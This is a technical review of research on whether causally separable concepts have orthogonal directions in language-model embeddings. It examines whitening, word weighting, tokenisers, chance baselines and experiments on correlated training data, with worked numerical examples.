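Suppose four words have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both entries have mean 0 and variance 0.5, and their covariance is zero because every word's vector has a zero entry. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore orthogonal under the inverse covariance, and each word's steering scores are twice the entries of its vector.

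These scores are uncorrelated but not independent. Each is nonzero for half of the words, so if they were independent, both would be nonzero for a quarter of the words. But they are never both nonzero, so if the first score is 2, the second must be 0.

The example is less artificial than it looks, because its points are the corners of the earlier square, rotated by 45 degrees and shrunk. The first axis now runs from male carpenter at (−1, 0) to female nurse at (1, 0), and the second from female carpenter at (0, −1) to male nurse at (0, 1). These two contrasts are not causally separable, because no word can stand for both a female nurse and a male nurse.

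Park and colleagues assume only that causally separable concepts have uncorrelated scores, so zero correlation doesn't show that concepts are separable. In the turned square, the covariance is zero, but the contrasts are neither independent nor separable. Strad reverses the assumption in a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, treating statistically independent directions as causally separable and low covariance as a sign of independence.

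Whitening doesn't determine which axes are meaningful. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that whitened vectors stay whitened when rotated. A whitened space therefore has infinitely many sets of axes with uncorrelated scores. The gender and job axes are one such set, and the diagonals of the square are another. A linear change of coordinates also can't make the third and higher moments of the word vectors (averages of products of three or more coordinates) the same in every direction, and dependence between scores can remain in those moments.

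Real word vectors show a good deal of such dependence. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, whitened 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They then applied independent component analysis, which looks for the rotation that makes the axes as independent as possible. Many of the resulting axes had a clear theme, such as food, or blood and organs.

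All pairs of axes were uncorrelated. To look for remaining dependence, Oyama and colleagues squared the scores on two axes, multiplied them and averaged the products over all words. For independent axes with variance 1, the average is 1. For the turned square, it would be 0. The average was 0.99 for an axis about dishes and sauces paired with one about statesmen and astronomers, 1.93 for the same food axis paired with one about beer and brewing, and 2.12 for an axis about blood and organs paired with one about mental disorders. The high values came from words that belong to both themes. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" scored high on both an axis about DNA and one about acids.

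When asked which axes were closer in meaning, GPT-4o mini chose an axis's most dependent partner over a weakly dependent one in 69% of comparisons and chose the weakly dependent one in 27%. So two directions can be exactly orthogonal after whitening and still be closely related. These vectors don't come from a large language model, but whitening uses the same arithmetic in one.

Gender and language could be dependent in this way too. In some vocabulary, half of the English words might have a gender, with as many female words as male ones, while none of the French words do. Knowing a word's language wouldn't help you predict whether it is female or male, so the covariance would be zero. But a word with a strongly female score would have to be English. This would violate Assumption 3.3 as stated, though not the weaker version that the proof needs.

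### Steering scores are not projections

A word's steering score uses the steering vector, not the gender direction. The dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction may seem like a natural measure of how strongly the word leans female, but orthogonality has no such simple meaning for that dot product.

If a vocabulary's covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), its inverse is 1/0.64 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1). Two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 1) then have an estimated inner product of (0.6 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0. The directions are therefore orthogonal under the estimated inner product, although they are 59 degrees apart under the ordinary one.

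If a word's vector is (x, y), its dot products with the two concept directions are x and 0.6x + y. Across all the words, these have variances of 1 and 2.08 and a covariance of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so their correlation is 1.2/√2.08, or 0.83. The steering scores for the same vectors are proportional to x − 0.6y and y, and their covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A researcher who computed only the dot products would find a strong correlation and might conclude that the model has mixed up the concepts.

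The concept direction can properly be used as a probe on contexts rather than words. Here too, the readings from orthogonal directions can have any correlation. In the four-word model, for example, the log odds of a woman and of a nurse are perfectly correlated across the hospital and building-site sentences.

In general, the covariance of two such log odds is γ_WᵀCov(λ)γ_Z, where Cov(λ) is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. Cov(λ) depends on which contexts people write and how often, and we can't determine that from a list of words.

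### Why count each word once?

The square shows why the uniform distribution in Assumption 3.3 matters. If each of the four words counts once, the covariance matrix is the identity, and the gender direction (1, 0) and the job direction (0, 1) are orthogonal.

Suppose we instead weight the words by their frequency in the nurses and carpenters example, where female nurses and male carpenters each make up 40% of mentions and the other two combinations 10% each. The variances are still 1, but the covariance is now 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1), again divided by 0.64. The normalised inner product of gender and job is −0.6, so the two directions are now 127 degrees apart, even though the model is the same.

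The steering vector for gender changes from (1, 0) to (1.56, −0.94), with these effects on the words' scores:

| Word for a | Share of text | Gender score, equal weights | Gender score, text weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.63 |
| Female carpenter | 10% | 1 | 2.50 |
| Male nurse | 10% | −1 | −2.50 |
| Male carpenter | 40% | −1 | −0.63 |

With equal weights, the two women have the same score, so steering doesn't affect the choice between nurse and carpenter. With text weights, the female carpenter scores four times as high as the female nurse. The inverse covariance subtracts the part of the gender coordinate that the job already predicts. Most nurses in this text are women, so being a woman adds little to the nurse's score.

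If we start from a context where all four words are equally likely and steer with the text-weighted vector until 80% of the people are women, the share of nurses falls from 50% to 30%. The vector pushes towards *carpenters*, against the stereotype, because it corrects for a correlation that isn't in the word vectors. With equal weights, the share of nurses stays at 50%.

For words that form an exact parallelogram, gender and job are independent within any single context. Weighting the words by the model's predictions in that context would therefore also make the two directions orthogonal. Weighting them by their frequency in text would add information about which situations people write about, which causal separability ignores. Equal weights leave that information out, and they give the right answer here because the vocabulary contains every combination once.

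But other work makes a good case for frequency weighting. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) object that most methods for whitening word vectors treat all words as equally common, when "the" is about a million times as frequent as "isotropy". They drew fifty words from a vocabulary with equal probability, and the sample included "skookum", "rubato" and "hexahedron". Fifty words drawn by frequency looked much more like English, and included "the", "of", "station" and "debate".

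The weighting made a large difference on a sentence-similarity benchmark. Vectors from GloVe, another older method, scored 46.2 out of 100 unprocessed, 52.2 after uniform whitening and 66.9 after frequency-weighted whitening. For word2vec, the scores were 57.0, 56.0 and 66.5.

This doesn't count against Park and colleagues' choice, because the benchmark measures agreement with human judgments of sentences, not whether one can change a concept in isolation. Using the fact that nurses in text are usually women can improve a similarity measure, but a vector for changing gender alone should not include that association.

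Researchers can easily weight words by frequency without meaning to. Yokoi and colleagues explain that if someone runs text through a model, collects an internal vector for each occurrence of a word and whitens the collection, common words count more because they contribute more vectors. This frequency weighting helped with sentence similarity in their tests of BERT, an earlier language model, which scored 64.9 with it and 60.5 after they corrected for it. But Assumption 3.3 gives no reason to expect separable concepts to be orthogonal in a space whitened this way.

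A third option is to compute the covariance with each word weighted by the probability the model gives it in one context. In their later work on softmax, Park and colleagues use this covariance to compute the small steps of dual steering. It equals the vocabulary covariance only if λ = 0, in which case the model gives every word the same probability. In practice, a model gives most of the probability to a few words. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the covariance contains no variation from "father" to "mother", and one can't invert it without adding a small constant to the diagonal.

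These weights determine how much a small change to the vector changes the output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used this kind of covariance to predict the effect of small changes to internal vectors in 11 models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Equal weights can't predict these effects, since no real sentence makes all words equally likely. They are suited to the narrower task of finding a vector that leaves the odds within certain word pairs unchanged in every context.

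### Lopsided vocabularies

Weighting every vocabulary entry equally relies on the vocabulary being roughly balanced, which depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into the model's words and word pieces. Tokenisers usually give whole entries to strings that are common in their training text and split up rarer ones. Frequency therefore still affects the covariance through the choice of entries, even though each entry counts once.

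Suppose that a vocabulary contains "king", "queen" and "roi" but splits "reine" into two pieces. Each word has two coordinates, gender (−1 for male, 1 for female) and language (−1 for English, 1 for French). Gender and language correlate at −0.5 across the three words, because the only female word is English. With the inverse covariance as the inner product, the directions of male⇒female and English⇒French are then 60 degrees apart instead of 90. A steering vector for gender would also make the output more French, raising the log odds of "roi" over "king" by half as much as those of "queen" over "king". Splitting "reine" doesn't make the concepts any less separable, since French still has a word for a queen.

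Extra entries distort the result in the same way. If a vocabulary had four entries each for female nurses and male carpenters, such as variants in spelling or capitalisation, and one each for female carpenters and male nurses, counting every entry once would give the same −0.6 as weighting by text.

One missing word makes little difference in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but a systematic gap could matter more. Words for women are often longer than the matching words for men, as with "prince" and "princess", so they are more likely to be split. Such gaps are probably larger in French, because about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was in English. Even when split words are left out of the counterfactual pairs, the covariance matrix still contains their pieces and not the whole words. So if two separable concepts are not orthogonal under the estimated inner product, the cause may be which words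 the tokeniser kept whole.

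## Measured angles between concept directions

Park and colleagues were the first to test whether separable concepts are orthogonal under the inverse-covariance inner product. They estimated directions for 27 concepts from the word vectors of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and computed the inner product of every pair.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Most of the concepts are grammatical. Ten change a verb, for example from "add" to "adding" or from "begin" to "beginner". Others involve adjectives, plurals, capital letters, gender, or relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Four translate words from one language to another, and one replaces common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible".

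Each direction is an average over a list of word pairs, and some lists were short because every word had to be a single token. Park and colleagues used 63 pairs for singular⇒plural and 46 for English⇒French, but only 5 for the prefix "un-" and 4 for the change from "he" to "his".

Their heatmap shows the absolute value of the inner product for all 351 pairs of concepts, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel or opposite. Most values are close to 0, and most of the larger ones are between two verb concepts or two language concepts. Capitalisation, as in "always" and "Always", also overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. The researchers suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have their own.

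Much of the block structure follows from subtraction. Suppose that English, French, German and Spanish have orthogonal vectors E, F, G and S, each of length 1. English⇒French is then F − E, and French⇒German is G − F. Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is −0.5, which the heatmap would show as 0.5. French⇒German and French⇒Spanish have a cosine of 0.5 because both start from French. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish have no language in common, so their cosine is 0.

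The measured values follow this pattern. English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish. The same arithmetic applies to the first six verb concepts, which are the six changes between "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Of their 15 pairs, 12 share a verb form. Concepts that share a value aren't separable, so the theory doesn't require them to be orthogonal. Four unrelated categories would produce the same blocks, so the blocks don't show that the model treats languages or verbs as related.

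### The ordinary dot product

Park and colleagues also drew the heatmap with the ordinary dot product and were surprised to find that most pairs of separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were still nearly orthogonal. They suggest that the initial weights, or some side effect of training, may have left the word vectors with similar variance in every direction, in which case whitening would change little.

The largest difference was for the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary dot product but much less under the inverse covariance. To see how this can happen, suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100 across the vocabulary and all others have a variance of 1. The directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, almost entirely because of the first coordinate. Whitening divides that coordinate by 10, and the cosine falls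 to 0.08.

In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product no longer reflected meaning, but the inner product based on the inverse covariance still did. The researchers suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words, which could make the origin of the space meaningful.

A drop in overlap is weak evidence that an inner product has captured meaning, since whitening could also reduce overlap between arbitrary directions. The increases are more informative, because a method that only pushed everything towards zero could not have produced them. English⇒French had low ordinary dot products with the other language concepts, and whitening raised its overlap with exactly the two that involve French.

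### How close to zero is chance?

The inner product of two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms that are as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages 0. Its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions.

About 95% of random pairs in LLaMA-2 would therefore fall between −0.031 and 0.031. Among 351 independent pairs, about 18 would fall outside that range by chance, on average. On a heatmap shaded from 0 to 1, values of 0.02 and 0.06 look almost the same, although 0.02 is an ordinary chance value and 0.06 is almost four standard deviations from zero.

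Whitening produces much the same result for individual words, whatever the model has learned. Let the n centred and whitened word vectors be the rows of a matrix H. Whitening means that HᵀH = nI. The table of all dot products between words is HHᵀ, and the squares of its entries add up to the same total as those of HᵀH, which is n²d. The diagonal holds the squared lengths of the words. These average d, so their squares add up to at least nd². What remains for the other n(n − 1) entries limits the typical dot product between two different words. Relative to the average squared length, its root mean square is at most

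√[(n − d) / ((n − 1)d)]

This bound is 0.015 for LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens and 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 256,000. It holds for any word vectors that can be whitened, including those of an untrained model.

Concept directions are averages over many words, so this bound doesn't apply to them directly. Small similarities between words can add up. Suppose that whitened words all have the same length, that two words for mammals typically have a cosine of 0.10, as do two words for birds, and that a mammal and a bird have a cosine of 0.05. The averages of 100 mammal words and 100 bird words then have a cosine of 0.46. Two concepts can therefore have a large inner product after whitening, but only if the small similarities are consistent across many words.

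Short lists of word pairs can instead hide a real overlap. Suppose 10% of the squared length of each pair's difference vector is common to all pairs for a concept, and the rest is unrelated noise. The common part then makes up 31% of the squared length of an average over 4 pairs, and 88% of an average over 63. If the true directions of two such concepts had a cosine of 0.4, and one was estimated from 4 pairs and the other from 63, the estimates would have a cosine of only about 0.21. A cosine near zero for "he"⇒"his", which has only four pairs, could therefore be due to the short list as much as to the model.

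### Joy, sadness and nonsense

Critics of this research tested how much orthogonality depends on meaning. They ran the published code for the extension to hierarchies on Gemma-2B, using their own categories. The extension represents a category such as "animal" by a single vector.

In one set, made up of emotions, joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Another set's five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things, were nearly orthogonal too. Random word vectors gave the same geometry, so the critics concluded that the published orthogonality was a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

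According to the critics, the original researchers replied with improved controls that shuffled the vectors among the words. They also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, and that there is no reason to expect a negative inner product. The critics still worried about steering, because if the two directions are orthogonal, moving away from sadness doesn't bring the output closer to joy.

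The reply about joy and sadness is right about the expected angle, but separability isn't needed to explain it. After whitening, the inner product of two category vectors equals the covariance of their scores across the vocabulary. Suppose 100 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens express joy, another 100 express sadness, and none express both. The correlation between the two categories is −0.0004, because nearly every token expresses neither emotion. So the two vectors would be almost exactly orthogonal even if no word could be both joyful and sad.

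Opposites get a strongly negative correlation only if most words have a position on the scale between them. Joy and sadness apply to a tiny part of the vocabulary, so this test was very unlikely to show them as opposites, and their orthogonality is not evidence that the model can vary them separately.

The random word vectors are the more serious problem for the original claim, because if they produce the same near-zero values as trained ones, those values can't show that training made the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. A large inner product between two separable concepts would still have contradicted the prediction. In the 27-concept heatmap, capitalisation and language come closest to doing so.

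### Shuffled words as a control

The published version of the hierarchy paper includes shuffled controls. Park and colleagues took noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a vector along which its words score similarly and stand out from other words.

The researchers first tested whether such vectors generalise by fitting each category's vector to 70% of its words and scoring the remaining 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the words' own vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This shows that a vector can be fitted to a random list of words, but it doesn't fit words outside the set used to compute it.

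The second comparison was between siblings, such as mammals and birds. According to the theory, both vectors contain the vector for "animal" plus a part of their own, so they should overlap substantially. They did with the real word vectors, but were nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Neither whitening nor high dimension produces this overlap.

The third comparison tested the theory's prediction that the step from parent to child, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is orthogonal to the parent's vector. The cosines were close to 0, but they were also close to 0 after shuffling, which Park and colleagues attribute to the word lists.

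Their example has a made-up child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent category that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The child and parent share three words, each with weight 1/3 in the child's average and 1/6 in the parent's, so their dot product is 3 × 1/18 = 1/6. The parent's dot product with itself is 6 × 1/36, which is also 1/6. The child vector minus the parent vector is therefore orthogonal to the parent vector, even though the categories are meaningless.

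To break this link, the researchers estimated each vector from 70% of the words, drawn separately for parent and child. The real vectors still gave values near 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2.

| Cosine between | Real word vectors | Shuffled word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings, such as mammal and bird | Substantial | Near 0 |
| Parent and step to child, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
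| Parent and step to child, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning. The −0.2 itself comes from sampling. A parent's vector overlaps fully with itself but only partly with the child's, because the samples for the two contain different words. With random word vectors and simple averages, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many.

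The real vectors avoid this because animal words share a component that outweighs the effect of which words happen to be in the sample. But once such a component exists, chance alone would make it nearly orthogonal to whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. The control is therefore better evidence that category vectors exist than that right angles play a special role.

Park and colleagues also run a control that replaces the parent with a random category. The cosine is then far from 0, and they conclude that high dimension can't explain their result. Lee and colleagues reject this argument in their 2026 survey. If r is the random category's vector and c is the child's, the dot product of c − r with r is c · r − r · r. The first term is near zero in high dimensions, but the second is the squared length of r, which is not near zero. If c and r are orthogonal and have equal length,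 the cosine is −0.71, so the control would have given a cosine far from 0 even if every vector were random.

Lee and colleagues also write that the observation about random concepts "later weakened" the claim that separable concepts are orthogonal. This seems fair for the near-zero values, but their objection to the random parent doesn't affect the sibling comparison or the held-out words, which are the stronger results. Park and colleagues found largely similar patterns for 364 verb categories and in LLaMA-3-8B. But in Gemma, the steps from parent to child were not orthogonal to the parent under the ordinary dot product.

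### Eight languages in three models

*When Language Representations Interact* applies the method of the 27-concept study to a larger set of languages, four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). It measures 31 concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Of these, 28 are contrasts between two of the languages, and three, including male⇒female, are unrelated to language.

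The word pairs came from a bilingual dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other four languages. The differences between paired words aligned well for male⇒female and for contrasts such as English⇒French, but less well for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The researchers caution that whitening can produce near-orthogonality in high-dimensional spaces, so they focus on the pairs that deviate from zero. They report that these deviations follow known relationships between languages. Larger values also occurred for languages that the models represent poorly.

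Not every deviation is informative. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs. In 168 of these, the two contrasts share a language and should overlap because of the subtraction described above. The other 210 pairs involve four different languages, such as Italian⇒Portuguese and French⇒Spanish.

How similarity between languages affects these pairs is less obvious than it may seem. If I, P, F and S are the vectors of the four Romance languages, the dot product of the two contrasts is

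(P − I) · (S − F) = P · S − P · F − I · S + I · F

If all four languages resemble each other equally, the terms cancel and the result is zero. The result is positive if, for example, Portuguese is closer to Spanish than to French and Italian is equally close to both. General family resemblance shows up only in contrasts between languages from different families. Suppose that languages in the same family have a cosine of 0.3 and languages in different families have a cosine of 0. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish then also have a cosine of 0.3, because both go from a Germanic to a Romance language. These two contrasts were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, so there is little sign of such a resemblance in that model, at least for this pair.

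The researchers also report that the four languages of a family form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron with one language at each corner, and that this simplex is roughly orthogonal to the vector for the whole family. The shape alone is not very informative, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and the critics found such shapes for nonsense categories too. The distances are more informative, because related languages lay closer together.

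### Shared meaning or shared words?

Chance and whitening explain most of the zero inner products but can't explain large ones, so the large ones are more informative. However, large inner products have several possible causes, and not all of them involve how a model represents concepts.

Some of the nonzero cosines between concept directions come from the word lists. The Italian, Portuguese, French and Spanish words for "for" are "per", "para", "pour" and "para". If the lists include these words, the same vector for "para" enters both Italian⇒Portuguese and French⇒Spanish. Even if all word vectors were random and orthogonal, these two differences would have a cosine of 0.5. If only 5 of the 30 pairs in each list shared a word in this way, the two concept directions would have a cosine of about 0.08, which is about five times the chance level in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

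Related languages share more spellings, so this effect would also increase with linguistic similarity. One could measure it by shuffling the vectors among the tokens. "Para" would get a new vector, but the same one in both lists, so any remaining overlap would come from the lists alone.

Other deviations come from pairs that change more than one thing. Park and colleagues' examples from their language lists include "April" and "avril", "ami" and "Freund", and "Arbeit" and "trabajo", which all change capitalisation as well as language. If adding a capital letter and changing the language are orthogonal changes of equal length, and half the pairs in a list do both, the estimated language direction has a cosine of 0.45 with capitalisation. *When Language Representations Interact* finds a similar overlap between German and capital letters and attributes it to spelling conventions that leave the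 concepts separable.

This overlap closely resembles the one between gender and occupation. Language and capitalisation can vary separately, but they are correlated in ordinary German, so a direction estimated from a list of ordinary German nouns reflects that correlation. Using verbs and adjectives instead, which German doesn't capitalise, would remove much of the overlap without changing the model.

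A deviation that survives such corrections would show that the vectors of many words for one concept lean consistently towards another concept. The overlap between mammals and birds is probably a deviation of this kind, since it disappears when the vectors are shuffled. But shuffling doesn't show whether the overlap comes from shared meaning or shared statistics, because it separates each word's vector from both the word's meaning and its use in the training text. Nava and Wyart's account, in which hierarchical geometry arises from which words occur together, predicts the same result.

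It may not always be possible to separate the two explanations, because a model learns what words mean largely from how people use them. *When Language Representations Interact* does offer some evidence on a narrower question, that an overlap can matter outside the word lists. The researchers computed the dot product of the Italian⇒Portuguese direction with the embedding vectors of passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French and Spanish passages had noticeably different scores, although neither language is part of that contrast. The male⇒female and German⇒English directions separated them far less.

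That result doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, because the model scores a word by taking the dot product of the context vector and the word vector. Spanish text apparently raises the odds of Portuguese words over Italian ones, compared with French text. Shared spellings could also partly explain this, because the model necessarily gives the Spanish "para" and the Portuguese "para" the same probability.

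## Models trained on data with known correlations

Nobody chose the correlations in LLaMA-2's training text, so it is hard to tell which of the angles between the model's concept directions depend on them. Researchers who build their own training data can set the correlation and see how the model's representations change. Most of these experiments use images, because a program can draw objects with any combination of size, colour and viewing angle.

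### When the factors really are independent

Many of the experiments come from research on *disentangled representations*, in which a model represents each factor of variation with its own number. The usual tool is the variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and another reconstructs the image from them. Standard methods also train the model to make the latents statistically independent.

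Methods that train a model's latents to be statistically independent assume that the true factors are independent too, as Träuble, Creager and colleagues explain in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). If the factors are independent, this requirement makes sense. One can measure independence without labels, and a model with one latent per factor can match the data distribution exactly, so separating the factors does not worsen the fit.

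Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn images of an object in a room. The object's size and the viewing angle were independent in the training data. Their entanglement score, which measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the latents, was 0.08 for size and angle, the same as for a typical pair of factors.

Even in this best case, independence doesn't determine the right latents. If two latents are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two new latents that are also independent, but each mixes both factors. Success therefore depends partly on the network's design, and it varies between datasets. In tests by Roth and colleagues, the widely used method β-VAE scored 70.7 out of 100 for disentanglement on Shapes3D, but only 32.2 on images of simple flat shapes and 25.6 on images of a robot arm.

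### Correlated training images

Body height and foot length are correlated, but we can easily imagine a tall person with small feet. Suppose both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Two independent latents, "size" and "proportion", can then reproduce the data perfectly:

height = 0.89 × size + 0.45 × proportion

foot length = 0.89 × size − 0.45 × proportion

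A model that draws height and foot length from two independent latents would produce too many tall people with small feet. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that when the true factors are not independent, a model with independent latents can match the data only if its latents mix the factors.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 2,880 of the study's 4,260 models on images in which two factors were correlated to varying degrees, using six standard methods. A parameter σ sets the strength of the correlation. At σ = 0.2, the viewing angle typically predicts the object's size to within a fifth of its range.

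| Correlation in the Shapes3D training images | Entanglement score, size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on the other datasets, with the robot arm's score, for example, rising only from 0.16 to 0.20. In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one latent typically moved size and angle along the correlation and another moved them against it, much like "size" and "proportion" in the example.

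"Entangled" here means that the latents don't match the factors one to one. One factor may still be able to change without the other. In the height example, neither latent changes height without also changing foot length, but adding 0.56 to "size" and 1.12 to "proportion" raises height by 1 and leaves foot length unchanged. Language models don't need a separate coordinate for each concept either, since a concept direction can point anywhere.

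The trained models seem to have had such directions. One of them correctly reconstructed images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with essentially zero probability in its training data. The latents of these images extended the grid formed by the latents of familiar images. A linear regression on 100 labelled images lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. Even with 10,000 labels, the score under strong correlation did not fall below 0.15. The regression failed in some settings, such as with factors that have no natural order, like colour.

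Träuble and colleagues got better results when they trained 360 more models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without labels for which factor it was. These are counterfactual pairs, like "king" and "queen". Many of the models reached a perfect disentanglement score however strong the correlation was, even though the pairs themselves followed the correlation and so the factors were not independent. For example, when only the size differed, both sizes were common at that viewing angle.

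### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Methods that lack pairs or labels can still aim for a weaker condition than independence. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) starts from a causal definition of disentanglement, under which the latents should represent features that don't affect each other. These features may still be correlated, for instance because they have a common cause.

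Wang and Jordan show that such features must have *independent support*, meaning that the range of possible values of one feature doesn't depend on the other, provided the common causes don't rule out any values. If two features each run from −1 to 1, a scatter plot of them fills a square, even if most of the points lie near one diagonal. Turning the axes by 45 degrees destroys this property, as in the turned square of word vectors, where one score had to be 0 if the other was at its maximum. The shape of the cloud can therefore be used to find the right axes even when the features are correlated and a search for statistically independent axes would miss them.

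Roth and colleagues arrived at the same idea separately and turned it into a training penalty. For each pair of latents, they take the values that occur in a batch of images, form every combination of them, and find the combination farthest from any actual image in the batch. The penalty is that distance. The median disentanglement scores on Shapes3D, always measured on uncorrelated test images, were:

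| Training images | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two correlated pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The support penalty helped even when the factors were independent. On the robot arm images, the best settings did not include the independence penalty. Correlation still made results much worse, as the last three rows show.

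Independent support is close to causal separability, but it is a property of a dataset. For example, gender and job don't have independent support in a text that mentions only female nurses and male carpenters. The penalty also still depends partly on how often combinations occur, because it is computed on batches. A combination that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 37% of random batches of 100 images, and the penalty for those batches is the same as if the combination were impossible. Independent support also doesn't show that one feature has no effect on another. Gender may affect occupation, for example, even when the two have independent support.

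Later methods in this tradition usually add other information. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) lists paired examples, extra labels and assumptions about sparsity.

### A language with one word per combination

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) built a miniature language whose concepts are all causally separable but not all statistically independent. It has three to seven binary concepts, and they are separable because every combination of values has its own word. A random graph determines which concepts depend on which. Each concept's probability, given the concepts it depends on, is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7.

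A context in this language specifies some of the concepts and leaves the others open. The model predicts the word using one vector per context, one vector per word, and softmax. The vectors are stored in lookup tables, so the architecture contains no information about which words share a concept.

The models still learned a clear direction for each concept. When pairs of words differed only in the same concept, the differences between their vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.97 with each other, and almost as high a cosine with the matching differences between context vectors. The directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, whether or not the graph connected those concepts. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the vectors in the main experiments had only as many dimensions as there were concepts, and the cosine of two random directions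 in seven dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.38.

The first example of nurses and carpenters, in which 40% of mentions were of female nurses and 10% of male nurses, helps to explain why correlation matters so little here. When the context specifies neither job nor gender, the odds of the word for a female nurse over the word for a male nurse are 4 to 1. If the context specifies a nurse, it rules out the words for carpenters and the probabilities become 80% and 20%, but the odds are still 4 to 1. The difference between the vectors of the two words for nurses must therefore have zero dot product with the change in the context vector.

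The same argument works for carpenters, with odds of 1 to 4. If the gender differences for both jobs point in the same direction, the gender direction has zero dot product with the change from a carpenter context to a nurse context. If that change also lines up with the job direction of the words, as it did in the simulations, gender and job are orthogonal. The paper's theorem covers only concepts that are separated in the graph, but this argument doesn't need that condition.

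A single gender direction can't produce odds of 4 to 1 for nurses and 1 to 4 for carpenters in the same context, but a result from Jiang and colleagues suggests how the gender differences could still be nearly parallel. A context that specifies a man gives every word for a woman a probability of zero, which softmax can only approach by pushing the scores ever further apart. They prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that this makes the gender difference vectors parallel. Odds of 4 to 1 require a score difference of only 1.39, so once the vectors are long, tilting them slightly away from the shared direction is enough to fit the frequencies.

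The choice of training contexts also matters. In an example with three concepts, the researchers trained a model only on contexts that specified both of the first two. The direction of the second concept then depended on the value of the first. Training on contexts that left each concept open in turn removed this dependence.

The paper's terminology obscures what the simulations show. Its introduction states that "independent concepts" will be almost orthogonal, and where the paper discusses independent concepts in detail, it means statistical independence. The orthogonality theorem is about "unrelated" concepts, which the paper defines by separation in the graph, also a statistical notion. (*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) had used "semantic independence" for a relation between words that need not be statistical.) But the simulated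 concepts, all of which were separable, were nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent, so statistical independence was not necessary for near-orthogonality.

The main simulations don't prove that separability produces right angles, because they contain no inseparable concepts for comparison. The closest comparison is a test in which some combinations of concepts never occurred. With 12 concepts, the word differences for a concept still had an average cosine of 0.90, but the average for context differences fell to 0.55. Jiang and colleagues suspect that too little training may be part of the reason.

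The correlations were also mild. With probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, no two concepts can have a correlation above 0.4, and most are far lower, compared with 0.6 for nurses and carpenters. Real models also fit the theory much less closely. In LLaMA-2, the average cosine between pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and the word pairs that distinguish them was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for pairs that didn't match.

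### Unseen combinations in vision models

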